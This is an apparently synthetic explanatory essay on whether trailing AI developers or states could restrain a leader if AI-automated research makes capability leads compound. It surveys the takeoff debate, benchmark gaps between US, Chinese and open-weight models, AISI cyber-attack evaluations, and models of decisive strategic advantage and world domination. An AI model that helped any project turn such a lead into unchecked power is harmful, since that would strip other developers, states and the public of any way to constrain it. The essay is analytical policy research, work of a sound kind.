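# Whether trailing AI developers can check a leader when capability leads compound

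## What it means to check a leader, and why the speed of AI progress matters

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and when one takes the lead, another usually reaches the same level within weeks or months. So far people have directed the research behind each new system, with growing help from AI. If AI systems take over most of that research, progress could speed up several times over, and a lead of a few months might then mean a much larger gap in capability. Researchers disagree about whether other developers or states could still restrain the leader in that case.

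Suppose a company has the best AI system in the world and its nearest rival needs three months to match it. The company's systems then begin to do most of its research, proposing experiments, writing and running the code, and interpreting the results. The next system they help build is better at all of this. After three months, the rival has matched the company's original system, but the company now has a better one. How much better is it, and can the rival still constrain the company?

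The leader is the company with the most advanced AI capabilities, whether or not it has released its best system. The term also covers the state that hosts the company. A trailing developer is a company or state-backed project that builds similar systems but is behind. Both depend on compute, the computing capacity used to train models, run experiments and operate the finished models. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, with or without human involvement. In an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz gives the usual reasons for expecting this process to be fast: a developer can run many copies of one system, and each copy can think much faster than a person.

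"Three months ahead" can refer to a time lead or a capability lead. The time lead is how long the trailing developer needs to reach the leader's current level. The capability lead is how much better the leader's system is at a given moment, which can be measured in months of progress at a stated pace. At a steady pace the two are equal. Suppose, though, that a developer's research becomes ten times faster once its AI systems take it over. If the rival reaches that point by its own efforts, three months after the leader, the leader has by then made thirty months of progress at the old pace. The time lead is still three months, but the capability lead has grown tenfold. If the rival's research instead speeds up on the same day as the leader's, the capability lead stays at three months of progress at the old pace, and the rival needs only about nine days to cover it.

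The speed of AI progress also matters because the people who would check the leader do not speed up with it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision forced within a day would have gone quite differently and carried far more risk. At that pace, the leader could produce a new class of weapon in three months, about the time a legislature takes to schedule a hearing.

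### Four kinds of check

A check is anything a rival does, or could credibly do, that stops the leader from acting as it likes. There are at least four kinds of check, and they require such different resources that a rival strong in one can be helpless in another.

The mildest check on a leader is a rival that customers and governments can turn to if the leader raises its prices, cuts off a customer or demands favours from a government. The rival needs enough compute to serve everybody who switches and a system on sale that is good enough for the job, which may be well short of the best. This check also depends on the leader wanting customers. A leader that keeps its best model to itself gives up revenue, but the rival's product then constrains it much less. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a set of notes for an online reading group, doubted that developers would find it hard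 to choose between selling and hoarding. She expected circumstances to make one option obviously better, and remarked that a lone inventor of writing would have been foolish to save it for a private grab at power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests preserving alternatives in advance by spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties.

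Defence is a more demanding check. The rival needs AI good enough to blunt whatever the leader's AI could do to it, for example by finding and repairing the software flaws that the leader's systems would exploit, or by directing its own forces against the leader's. It must be close to the leader in the fields where an attack would come, though not in every field. Its defences must also be in place before the attack, and deploying them takes time even when AI designs them in minutes.

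A rival with mediocre AI, or none, may still be able to deny the leader something it needs or threaten something it values. Somebody else may control the leader's supply of chips, electricity or money, and missiles can hit its data centres. Mateusz lists the ways China might respond to an American project aimed at dominance: it could start its own project, hinder the American one or, in the extreme case, strike first. The rival needs either control over an input that the leader cannot soon replace or a means of doing harm, and the leader must believe the rival will use it. The rival also has to know when to act, so its threat has little force if the leader can hide when that time has come. According to Grace's summary of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), outsiders could probably monitor a very large AI project but would struggle to trace a small one designed for secrecy,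 and authorities might simply fail to notice what was going on.

The last check is bargaining over the pace of development. A rival's offer to slow down matters to the leader only if the rival is close enough behind for the leader to fear being overtaken. A rival further back has to offer access to a market or the lifting of a threat, so bargaining power mostly comes from the other checks. Each side must also be able to verify that the other is keeping the agreement. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a proposal under which the United States and China would agree on how fast to go and audit each other's chips. The United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were at sites open to American auditors, and China would have similar assurance about American chips. Inspection on that scale takes a long time to set up, so negotiations that start when the leader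 is already pulling away may not leave enough time for it.

A company whose model is nearly as good as the leader's gives customers an alternative and may give them some defence, but it cannot turn off the leader's electricity. A state with no notable AI developer has nothing to sell to the leader's customers, but it could halt the leader's expansion if it had the only factory for some part of the leader's chips.

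### Rival companies and rival states

Companies in the same country are subject to the same laws, hire from the same pool of people and often buy from the same suppliers. They can compete, sue or lobby, but they cannot lawfully use force or impose sanctions on each other, so their own checks are mostly alternatives and defence. Anything stronger has to come through their government, which has its own aims. It might break the leader up, or it might take the leader over and direct the rivals' compute to it as well, which would leave only foreign states as checks. Bostrom expected large powers that saw an intelligence explosion coming to want to monitor or take control of the projects involved. Five people can control a system that ten thousand engineers work on, and Bostrom, in Grace's summary, separates the size of the group that does the work from the size of the group that controls it.

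States can restrict exports, spy, sabotage and threaten war even when their own AI developers are years behind, so the time lead is a poor guide to what a rival state can do. In the comments on Grace's notes, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to get away with stealing the world's resources. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone worried about a runaway company, but less so if the state that confiscates the assets then becomes the leader.

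### Where the dispute comes from

The idea that AI could speed up its own development is about sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. The passage does not address what would happen to the owner of the second ultraintelligent machine.

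Bostrom took up that question half a century later. His argument starts with what he called the crossover, the point after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work. *Superintelligence 6*, another set of notes from the reading group, describes the next step, which is that smarter systems are better at improving themselves, so the effort going into improvement climbs after the crossover, while the difficulty of each further improvement probably falls. Bostrom concluded that the passage from roughly human level to superintelligence would more likely take minutes to years than decades. He then compared this with past gaps between competing projects, which ran from a few months to a few years. If the passage takes a week and the leader is three months ahead, the leader finishes before the rival begins. Even a rival that has begun may still be far less capable when the leader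 finishes, because capability rises fastest at the end.

This argument depends on the ratio of the lead to the length of the takeoff. A three-month lead would decide the outcome if the takeoff lasted a week, but would hardly matter if it lasted thirty years. The leader could gain what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. People disagree about how large a lead that would take. Bostrom added that ideas might leak and regulators might intervene, both of which would narrow the gap.

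The economist Robin Hanson had been arguing against this picture since 2008, in a debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that the two later turned into a book. In a 2014 reply to Bostrom on his blog Overcoming Bias, he asked how a single project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could innovate faster than everybody else put together. In Hanson's view, intelligence is a name for being good at many mental tasks, each of which draws on many separate modules, so there is no one place to improve it. He compared the lone project to a medieval blacksmith who hopes to forge "industry" in his smithy and carry it into the town square. Better software may well help people write better software, but if it helps outsiders nearly as much as the project, the project gains little on the rest of the world. Keeping everything secret would not solve this, because the project would then earn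 nothing from its work.

Hanson bases his position on the empirical claim that innovation is not very "lumpy". In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he cites research finding that innovation consists mostly of many small improvements, with only an occasional larger one. *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) repeats the point and adds that single projects rarely keep powerful techniques secret for long.

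Christiano replied to Bostrom in a guest contribution to Grace's notes. He argued that new technologies usually spread because a small group with a technical edge still does further research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless its edge is large enough to outweigh its small size. He expected the group would normally sell or lease its technology. In wartime it may hold back, but then coalitions form and share technology until only a handful of factions are left. He estimated that to win alone, a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become something like 10,000 times more productive. Its work would then equal about $10 trillion of ordinary effort, which he described as still a modest fraction of world output. A project that spent $100 billion would reach the same total with a hundredfold gain.

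One commenter objected that a project need not outproduce the world if it can outmatch the world's armies, or steal. Christiano did not change his view on theft, but he conceded that if the capacity to do AI research quickly went from a small part of the world's resources to most of them, a company that owned 0.01% of those resources could end up with 90%. He thought this not too likely, and even less likely if people saw it coming.

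By 2018 Christiano had taken over from Hanson as the main defender of the gradual view, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. His essay "Takeoff Speeds" predicts that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, which would still be fast. He expects near-equals in such a world because somebody will have a slightly worse AI before anybody has an incredibly intelligent one, and the slightly worse AI will confer almost the same military capabilities. Yudkowsky attacked this step in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He pointed out that an hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, there was a reactor that was almost critical, and it produced next to no power. He made the same point about chimpanzees, which have perhaps 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10%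 of the human effect on the world. Daniel Kokotajlo challenged Christiano's conclusion on different grounds, arguing in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that even gradual progress might leave one project dominant, though he later called one of his key arguments flawed.

The case for a lasting lead therefore depends on the leader's research speeding up more than its rivals' does, and on the methods behind the speed-up mostly not spreading to them. For the leader to become impossible to check, the lead must also turn into power before anyone who could withhold chips or fire missiles decides to act. Christiano and Hanson's case depends on rivals inventing, buying or copying most of what makes the leader fast before the leader is out of reach. It also assumes that a rival who is slightly behind is only slightly weaker. If that assumption is wrong, a rival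 could be certain to catch up in three months and still have no defence until then.

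## How far behind trailing developers have been

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which came third on one widely read ranking of AI models. A careful analyst could have defended saying it was six weeks, five months or nearly nine months behind the best American systems. These figures differ because they measure different things, only some of which are relevant to whether a trailing developer can check a leader.

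### How to measure a gap

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, scores models on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as mathematics or coding. A simple average would mislead, because developers run their models on different benchmarks and some benchmarks are much harder than others. Epoch instead borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory, which the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes. Each AI model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. Epoch looks for the values that best fit all the scores on record under the rule

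expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. If the difficulty is 150 and the slope is 0.1, a model with a capability of 158 would score about 69%, but with a slope of 0.3 it would score 92%. The same difference in capability can look small on one test and large on another, which is the reason for using a common scale. On that scale GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150, and the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024.

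Most published figures measure the lag, which is how long ago the leader had the capability the trailing developer has now. The time lead is how long the trailing developer will take to reach the leader's current capability, so nobody can measure it until that happens. If the leader has just sped up and the others have not, the lag understates the time lead, because it describes the period before the change. The capability lead on the ECI is a difference in points.

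Epoch AI compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which customers can reach only through the developer. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag since that date averaged four months. The gap in scores averaged 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), which is more than six months of progress at 15 points a year.

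Most of this difference comes from a generous rule for ties. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as caught up with an older closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of them. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months.

On the last day of the period, for example, the strongest open-weight model in Epoch's table was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, with 151.6 points. Google DeepMind had passed that level with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, a little over six months earlier. But by May the best closed model was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, nearly 8 points ahead of Kimi K2.6. Epoch compares a gap of that size to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, so converting points into months depends on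 which developer's pace one uses.

The four-month lag may be the right measure for a rival that wants to offer customers an alternative, since customers who cannot tell two models apart will not care which has the higher estimate. The gap in points is the better measure for a rival that has to defend itself against the leader's newest system.

### Turnover at the top

Epoch AI also recorded which model had the highest score from March 2023 to June 2026. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. No later model led for nearly as long. OpenAI's o1, the company's first model to work through problems at length before answering, led for 98 days. The 17 models that led after GPT-4 did so for a median of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offers two interpretations of this history, that GPT-4 was an outlier at launch and that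 competition has since become fiercer, with smaller and more frequent improvements.

The seven-week figure is for a single model, and a company can stay on top much longer by replacing its own model. OpenAI's o1-mini took first place on 12 September 2024 and lost it after 96 days to o1, also from OpenAI. Together they led for more than six months. Going by the scores and dates in Epoch's tables, OpenAI led again from 16 April to 18 November 2025, with o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro in turn. Its rivals were not far behind during those seven months. When GPT-5 came out, Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, was about 3 points behind, or a little over two months at the usual pace.

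Some of the changes at the top are too small to trust, since Epoch counts any increase in the estimated score as a new lead. In its June 2026 table, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0, but the uncertainty interval around each score was more than ten points wide. Epoch also recalculates old scores as new results come in. In the May table, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 156.6 points, which put Google DeepMind in the lead for two weeks after the model's release in February. In the June table it had 155.1, less than GPT-5.3 Codex, so Google was no longer counted as having led for those two weeks.

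Companies well outside the leading group can also nearly catch up with the leader. Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025, scored 133. A year later the leader was about 25 points ahead of it, or some 20 months of progress. On 8 April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, which scored about 155, some 3 points behind the leader. Meta had the money and chips to do this, which many trailing developers lack.

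### Open-weight and Chinese models

The gap between the United States and China has been wider than the gap between the leading American companies. According to Epoch AI, American developers built every model that led the index between 2023 and the end of 2025, and the best Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The lag ranged from four months to fourteen, with the maximum in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Epoch measured the lag for each day by finding the last date when the leading American model was no better than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had yet passed o3, which OpenAI had released that April.

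Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so estimates of the open-weight lag and the Chinese lag mostly compare the same models. Yet Epoch's average lag for open-weight models from January 2023 to October 2025 was only three months, against seven for Chinese models over nearly the same period. The generous tie rule probably explains part of the difference. Meta explains another part, because until about mid-2024 its Llama models kept open-weight models closer to the frontier than Chinese models were.

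Analysts disagree about whether the lag has been shrinking. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open models took to match the closed model that opened each era. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview and 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each era, but this trend is based on three intervals and depends on which model one picks to open an era. For example, GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and open models took six months to match it.

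How fast the gap appears to be closing also depends on the starting date. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an alternative to the ECI that gives more weight to coding and agentic tasks. On that index, the Chinese company DeepSeek was 9.8 months behind with its V3 model in December 2024, and the best open model was 3.4 months behind in June 2026. But a month after V3, DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1-preview on several benchmarks 4.3 months after o1-preview's release. Measured from R1, the gap has shrunk by only about a month. Epoch's own average for open-weight models rose slightly, from three months to four. Most likely, the lag widens when a closed developer makes an advance and narrows when another developer copies it, with no steady trend in either direction.

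### One model, several answers

Kimi K3's estimated lag depends on the measure used. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12. None of the 35 tested cyber skills or biology, and few tested mathematics. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 put K3 between 1.2 and 1.6 months behind. K3's preliminary ECI score of 155.5 put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch keeps mostly private, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

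All of those figures measure past gaps. scaling01 also estimated when Chinese developers would reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April 2026 and offered only to selected partners. If Moonshot and its Chinese rival Zhipu AI kept to their own trends, Moonshot would reach that level 8.6 months after the announcement and Zhipu 8.8 months after. The trend for Chinese models as a whole gave eleven months. These extrapolations have wide error bars and rely on an estimated score for Mythos Preview, because Epoch had not given it one. They still come closer to measuring the time lead than the 1.2-month figure does, because they concern the leader's current level.

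Press reports often give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports an estimate by Bloomberg's research arm that the performance gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. On the ECI, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had 152.7 points in June and GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.3. The difference of 8.6 points amounts to about seven months of progress. It is also about 5% of the higher score, but that percentage depends on the scale's zero, which is arbitrary.

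Six to seven months is a reasonable backward-looking estimate of the Chinese lag in late 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index in late November, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in a way that disadvantaged the Chinese models, so these scores are not directly comparable with those from the summer. Tom's Hardware also cites an Epoch estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and reports that the Chinese lag might widen to nine months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives six to seven months, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half. These figures may well come from the same index, so their agreement is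 weaker evidence than it seems. But Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* observes that evaluations had put Chinese models months behind throughout the previous year, even while commentators kept announcing that China was catching up.

### One simulated attack, several models

A rival's ability to defend itself depends heavily on cyber skills. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The test allows an unusually clean comparison because every model attacks the same network and either finishes or does not.

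| Model | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Announced 7 April 2026 | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Released 23 April; result published 30 April | Finished in 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Result published in May | Finished in 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, later tests | Result published in May | Finished in 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu AI) | Released 16 June; result published in July | Stalled after about step 11 |

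Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, and AISI reported that it completed 22 on average. Sixteen days after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI released a model that could also finish. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) noted that the head start Anthropic had promised cyber defenders was disappearing faster than expected. Each model had ten attempts, which is too few to tell whether a model that finishes three times is better than one that finishes twice.

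In May Anthropic's model pulled ahead again. The newer version that AISI tested was also the first to complete a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI noted that capability can jump without a new release. A rival that watched only for product launches would have missed this jump.

Chinese developers were much further back. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that the leading open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on 70 short tasks that each tested a specific skill. On the simulated networks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few networks. But a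 real attack is a long chain of steps, so the longer lag may be more relevant for a rival that needs a defence.

The estimate of four to seven months also leaves out the jump of April 2026. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both predate it, so GLM-5.2 had caught up with the frontier as it was before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and its American counterpart found Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 but still far behind the American leaders at attacking software.

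Even finishing the exercise does not prove that a model could break into a well-guarded company, because the simulated networks have no active defenders and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm.

### What benchmarks and release dates hide

Across 17 benchmarks, the best open models in mid-2026 were four to six months behind closed models on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions are not publicly available. These figures count the months between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each of a series of score thresholds on each benchmark. The larger gap on private tests would be expected if trailing developers tune their models to public tests more than leaders do. Developers can train on tasks that resemble a public benchmark, which raises a model's score more than its usefulness, but private benchmarks are harder to prepare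 for.

The private figure may be somewhat too high, because testers often keep their questions secret by running Chinese models on third-party servers, where setup faults can lower the results. Some of the private benchmarks are also only partly private. I still expect the true gap in everyday work to be closer to the private figure than to the public one.

Cloutier and colleagues report that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the benchmarks they chose, but that they still preferred Fable for their own daily work, partly because Anthropic's tools around the model are better.

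Benchmarks can also understate the gap as models improve. Once the leading models solve nearly every task, the leader's score can barely rise while the trailing developer's still can, so the measured gap shrinks even if the real one does not. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had saturated AISI's test environment by May 2026, so a test that was informative in April could hardly rank the leaders a month later.

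Release dates can also misstate the gap between developers, because a developer may have a model long before outsiders can test it. Cloutier and colleagues put the time between the end of GPT-4's training and its release at 218 days. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it almost four months later. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public heard of it. Counting from that date, GPT-5.5 arrived two months after Mythos Preview rather than sixteen days. But OpenAI's staff presumably had GPT-5.5 before its release too, and outsiders don't know for how long, so the real gap between the two companies could have been longer or shorter than either figure.

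A withheld model, which its developer uses internally or gives only to selected customers, can be missing from the record. Epoch's table has no score for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. scaling01 estimates that it would have scored about 161, roughly 3 points more than GPT-5.4 Pro, the best model on the index when Anthropic announced it. Epoch's chart shows OpenAI leading throughout March and April 2026, although Anthropic probably had the strongest model for part of that time. The omission lasted only weeks, but this is the kind of lead a rival would most need to know about.

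### Why past turnover is limited evidence

Seventeen new leaders emerged in a little over two years, which is strong evidence that leaders could be overtaken. No company found a method that kept all its rivals behind for much more than a year, and Meta made up most of a 20-month gap with one release. The number of leads that ended also counts against the claim that a lead of a few months was already decisive in 2024 or 2025.

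These leads ended under particular conditions, however. People did most of the research, and the frontier moved at a fairly steady 15 points a year, so a seven-week lead amounted to about 2 points. Several companies could afford to compete at the top. Leaders also put most of their best models on sale within months, which let rivals study them. That access may matter a great deal for China. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice their actual lag, if they could not follow closely behind American ones.

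None of the 17 changes happened while one developer's AI systems were doing most of its research and its rivals' were not. More changes of the same kind would make the estimate of past leads more precise, but would not show how long a lead lasts under those conditions. Conditions could also favour the trailing developers, for instance if the leader sold the AI that speeds up research to everyone. But if the leader's research ran ten times faster for seven weeks and its nearest rival's did not, the leader would gain about 20 points. That is more than the distance between o1 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which took the whole industry sixteen months to cover.

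## When accelerating research widens a lead and when it does not

A leader pulls further ahead if only its own research speeds up, but the effect on its lead is much less clear if its rivals' research speeds up too. Daniel Kokotajlo tried to work this out in 2019 and made an instructive mistake, which he later found and corrected.

Kokotajlo's essay, which AI Impacts published, starts from Christiano's forecast that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed. Kokotajlo thought that even then, a project could break away without out-inventing the rest of the world combined. In his model, each project makes discoveries and either publishes or hoards them. A project can use everything that any project has published, plus its own hoard. So the project with the largest hoard has the most to work with, even if the others together make far more discoveries.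 If knowing more also helps a project discover more, the largest hoard grows fastest.

Kokotajlo thought that at several points in the past 300 years, a great power thirty years ahead of everybody else could have conquered them. If progress were ten to a hundred times faster, the equivalent lead would be four months to three years. He saw at least a 30% chance that some project would be able to dominate the world, even in Christiano's gradual future. In the scenario he sketched, the leading companies become secretive early on, and leaks, spying and sales cut the top project's lead from a year to six months. He wrote that six months would by then be worth 15 to 150 years of Industrial Revolution progress, though a speed-up of ten to a hundred times would make it 5 to 50 years.

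### Leads in ideas and leads in time

Kokotajlo corrected the argument in early 2021, in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a capability lead, such as being 90 hoarded ideas ahead of a rival, with a time lead, such as being three years ahead. If everybody starts making discoveries ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many hoarded ideas to stay three years ahead.

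Kokotajlo compared two projects that hoard everything with identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp, one three seconds after the other. The distance between the cars grows while they speed up, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

Since few projects could keep all their discoveries to themselves, he then imagined a leader that makes 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from public research. The public research speeds up the leader and the second project equally. The leader still pulls slightly further ahead through its own discoveries, but both projects now advance so fast that the second reaches any given level of capability soon after the first.

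A hypothetical example shows how a lead can grow in capability while shrinking in time. Suppose the leader starts three months ahead, and public research then gives each project nine months of progress, measured at the old pace, every month. The leader's own research adds one more month of progress each month, and the rival's adds 0.7. After six months, the leader's capability lead has grown from 3 to 4.8 months of old-pace progress. But the rival now moves at 9.7 times the old pace, so it needs only about two weeks to cover that distance.

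Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. He still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably achieve dominance. One commenter asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas anyway. Kokotajlo agreed that it might and called his own model a bit janky. If the commenter is right, the correction matters less than it first appears to, because the distance between the cars does not shrink in either of Kokotajlo's examples.

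### Three months ahead and ten times faster

Much therefore depends on whose research speeds up, and when. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and AI makes research ten times as fast, so that a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. A speed-up of that size is speculative, but *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, if the returns to research stayed at their estimated levels and no other bottleneck emerged.

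It helps to count progress in old-pace months, where one old-pace month is what a developer achieved in a month before the speed-up.

If both developers accelerate privately on the same path, with one three months behind the other, the leader's capability lead grows to the equivalent of 30 months of progress at the old pace and stays there, while its time lead remains three months.

If the speed-up reaches both developers on the same day and the leader adds nothing private, the time lead shrinks to about nine days. The rival still catches up only if the leader makes no progress during those days.

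If only the leader accelerates, in six months it makes as much progress as it would have made in 60 months at the old pace, while the rival makes six months' worth. With its original three-month lead, the leader is then 57 months ahead, so a rival still at the old pace would need almost five years to reach the leader's level at that point.

| Who speeds up tenfold | Capability lead after six months, in old-pace months | Time lead after six months |
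|---|---|---|
| Each developer, on reaching the same level | 30 | 3 months |
| Both developers on the same day | 3 | About 9 days |
| Only the leader | 57 | 57 months |

For the first three months, the gap is the same whether the leader accelerates alone or its rival is about to speed up too, and it reaches 30 old-pace months at the end of the third month. An outside government that measured the gap perfectly at that point would still not know whether the rival was three months behind or thirty. It would also need to know whether the rival's research was about to speed up, which depends on the rival's compute and methods.

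The same reasoning applies when research speeds up gradually, though the numbers differ. If both developers follow the same path, the capability lead in old-pace months equals the time lead multiplied by the leader's average pace since it was where the rival is now. For example, if the leader's pace rises by a constant percentage each month until it reaches ten times the old pace after a year and a half, a leader with a three-month time lead is about 25 old-pace months ahead at that point. The gap reaches 30 three months later, when the rival has also reached the full pace.

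A shared speed-up could even put the rival ahead. In *Parker Whitfill's Quick takes*, the economist imagines OpenAI using GPT-6 to train GPT-7 and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. If a fast follower can then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9, it takes the lead without having paid to train GPT-7 or GPT-8. This works only if the follower can use the leader's latest model for research. A leader keeps more of the speed-up private if it uses its best model only internally or finds a way to stop competitors from using it for AI research.

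The size of a private speed-up also depends on how much of the leader's progress comes from its own research. If the leader that gets 90% of its progress from public research makes only its in-house research ten times as fast, its total pace rises from 1 to 1.9, since the in-house part goes from 0.1 to 1 and the public part stays at 0.9. After six months it is 8.4 old-pace months ahead, which is much more than three but far less than 57. Public research now accounts for less than half of the leader's progress, down from 90%, and that share will keep shrinking if in-house research continues to speed up while public research does not.

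So it matters whether copying would speed up along with invention. Kokotajlo debated this with Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. Kokotajlo argued that even if the leader invented things a hundred times as fast, people elsewhere would still need about as long as ever to take apart a new product and work out how to make it. Davidson did not see why working from clues should speed up less than designing from scratch, since super-smart AI would be doing both. Kokotajlo had been imagining a rival with only human engineers, and he agreed that one with its own superintelligent workforce might copy almost a hundred times as fast. A trailing developer would probably be somewhere in between, with AI that speeds up its copying less than the leader's AI speeds up invention. If so, copying becomes less effective as the capability lead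 widens and the rival needs it more.

### Growth that feeds on itself

A sudden jump to ten times the old pace keeps the arithmetic simple. If AI does the research, though, the pace would probably keep changing, because each improvement helps to produce the next. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines the equation that researchers most often use to describe this:

dA/dt = kA^(1+e)

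Here A is the AI's capability, k sets the overall speed and e measures the strength of the feedback. In recent work A usually stands for efficiency, the amount of AI labour a developer gets from a given amount of compute. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling A doubles the AI workforce. That multiplies the rate of discovery by 2^λ, where λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. But doubling A also uses up the easier ideas, which divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β. So e equals λ − β, which is positive if the effect of the larger workforce outweighs that of the harder problems.

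When e is 0, A grows exponentially and always takes the same time to double. When e is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Ord illustrates this with a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which AI takes over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

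At the end of the four years, A becomes infinite in the equation. Mathematicians call this point a singularity, or blow-up date. Ord is not sure that anybody in the field expects A to become infinite in reality. The equation will stop fitting before then, but it may hold for long enough to matter.

For e = 1, solving the equation gives the leader's capability as

A = 1 / (k(T − t)),

where T is the leader's blow-up date and t is the present. A rival on the same curve three months later has a blow-up date of T + 3, measuring time in months. Dividing one capability by the other gives a ratio of (T − t + 3) / (T − t). The table sets the leader's capability to 1 a year before its blow-up date.

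| Months until the leader's blow-up date | Leader's capability | Rival's capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 12 | 3 | 4 |

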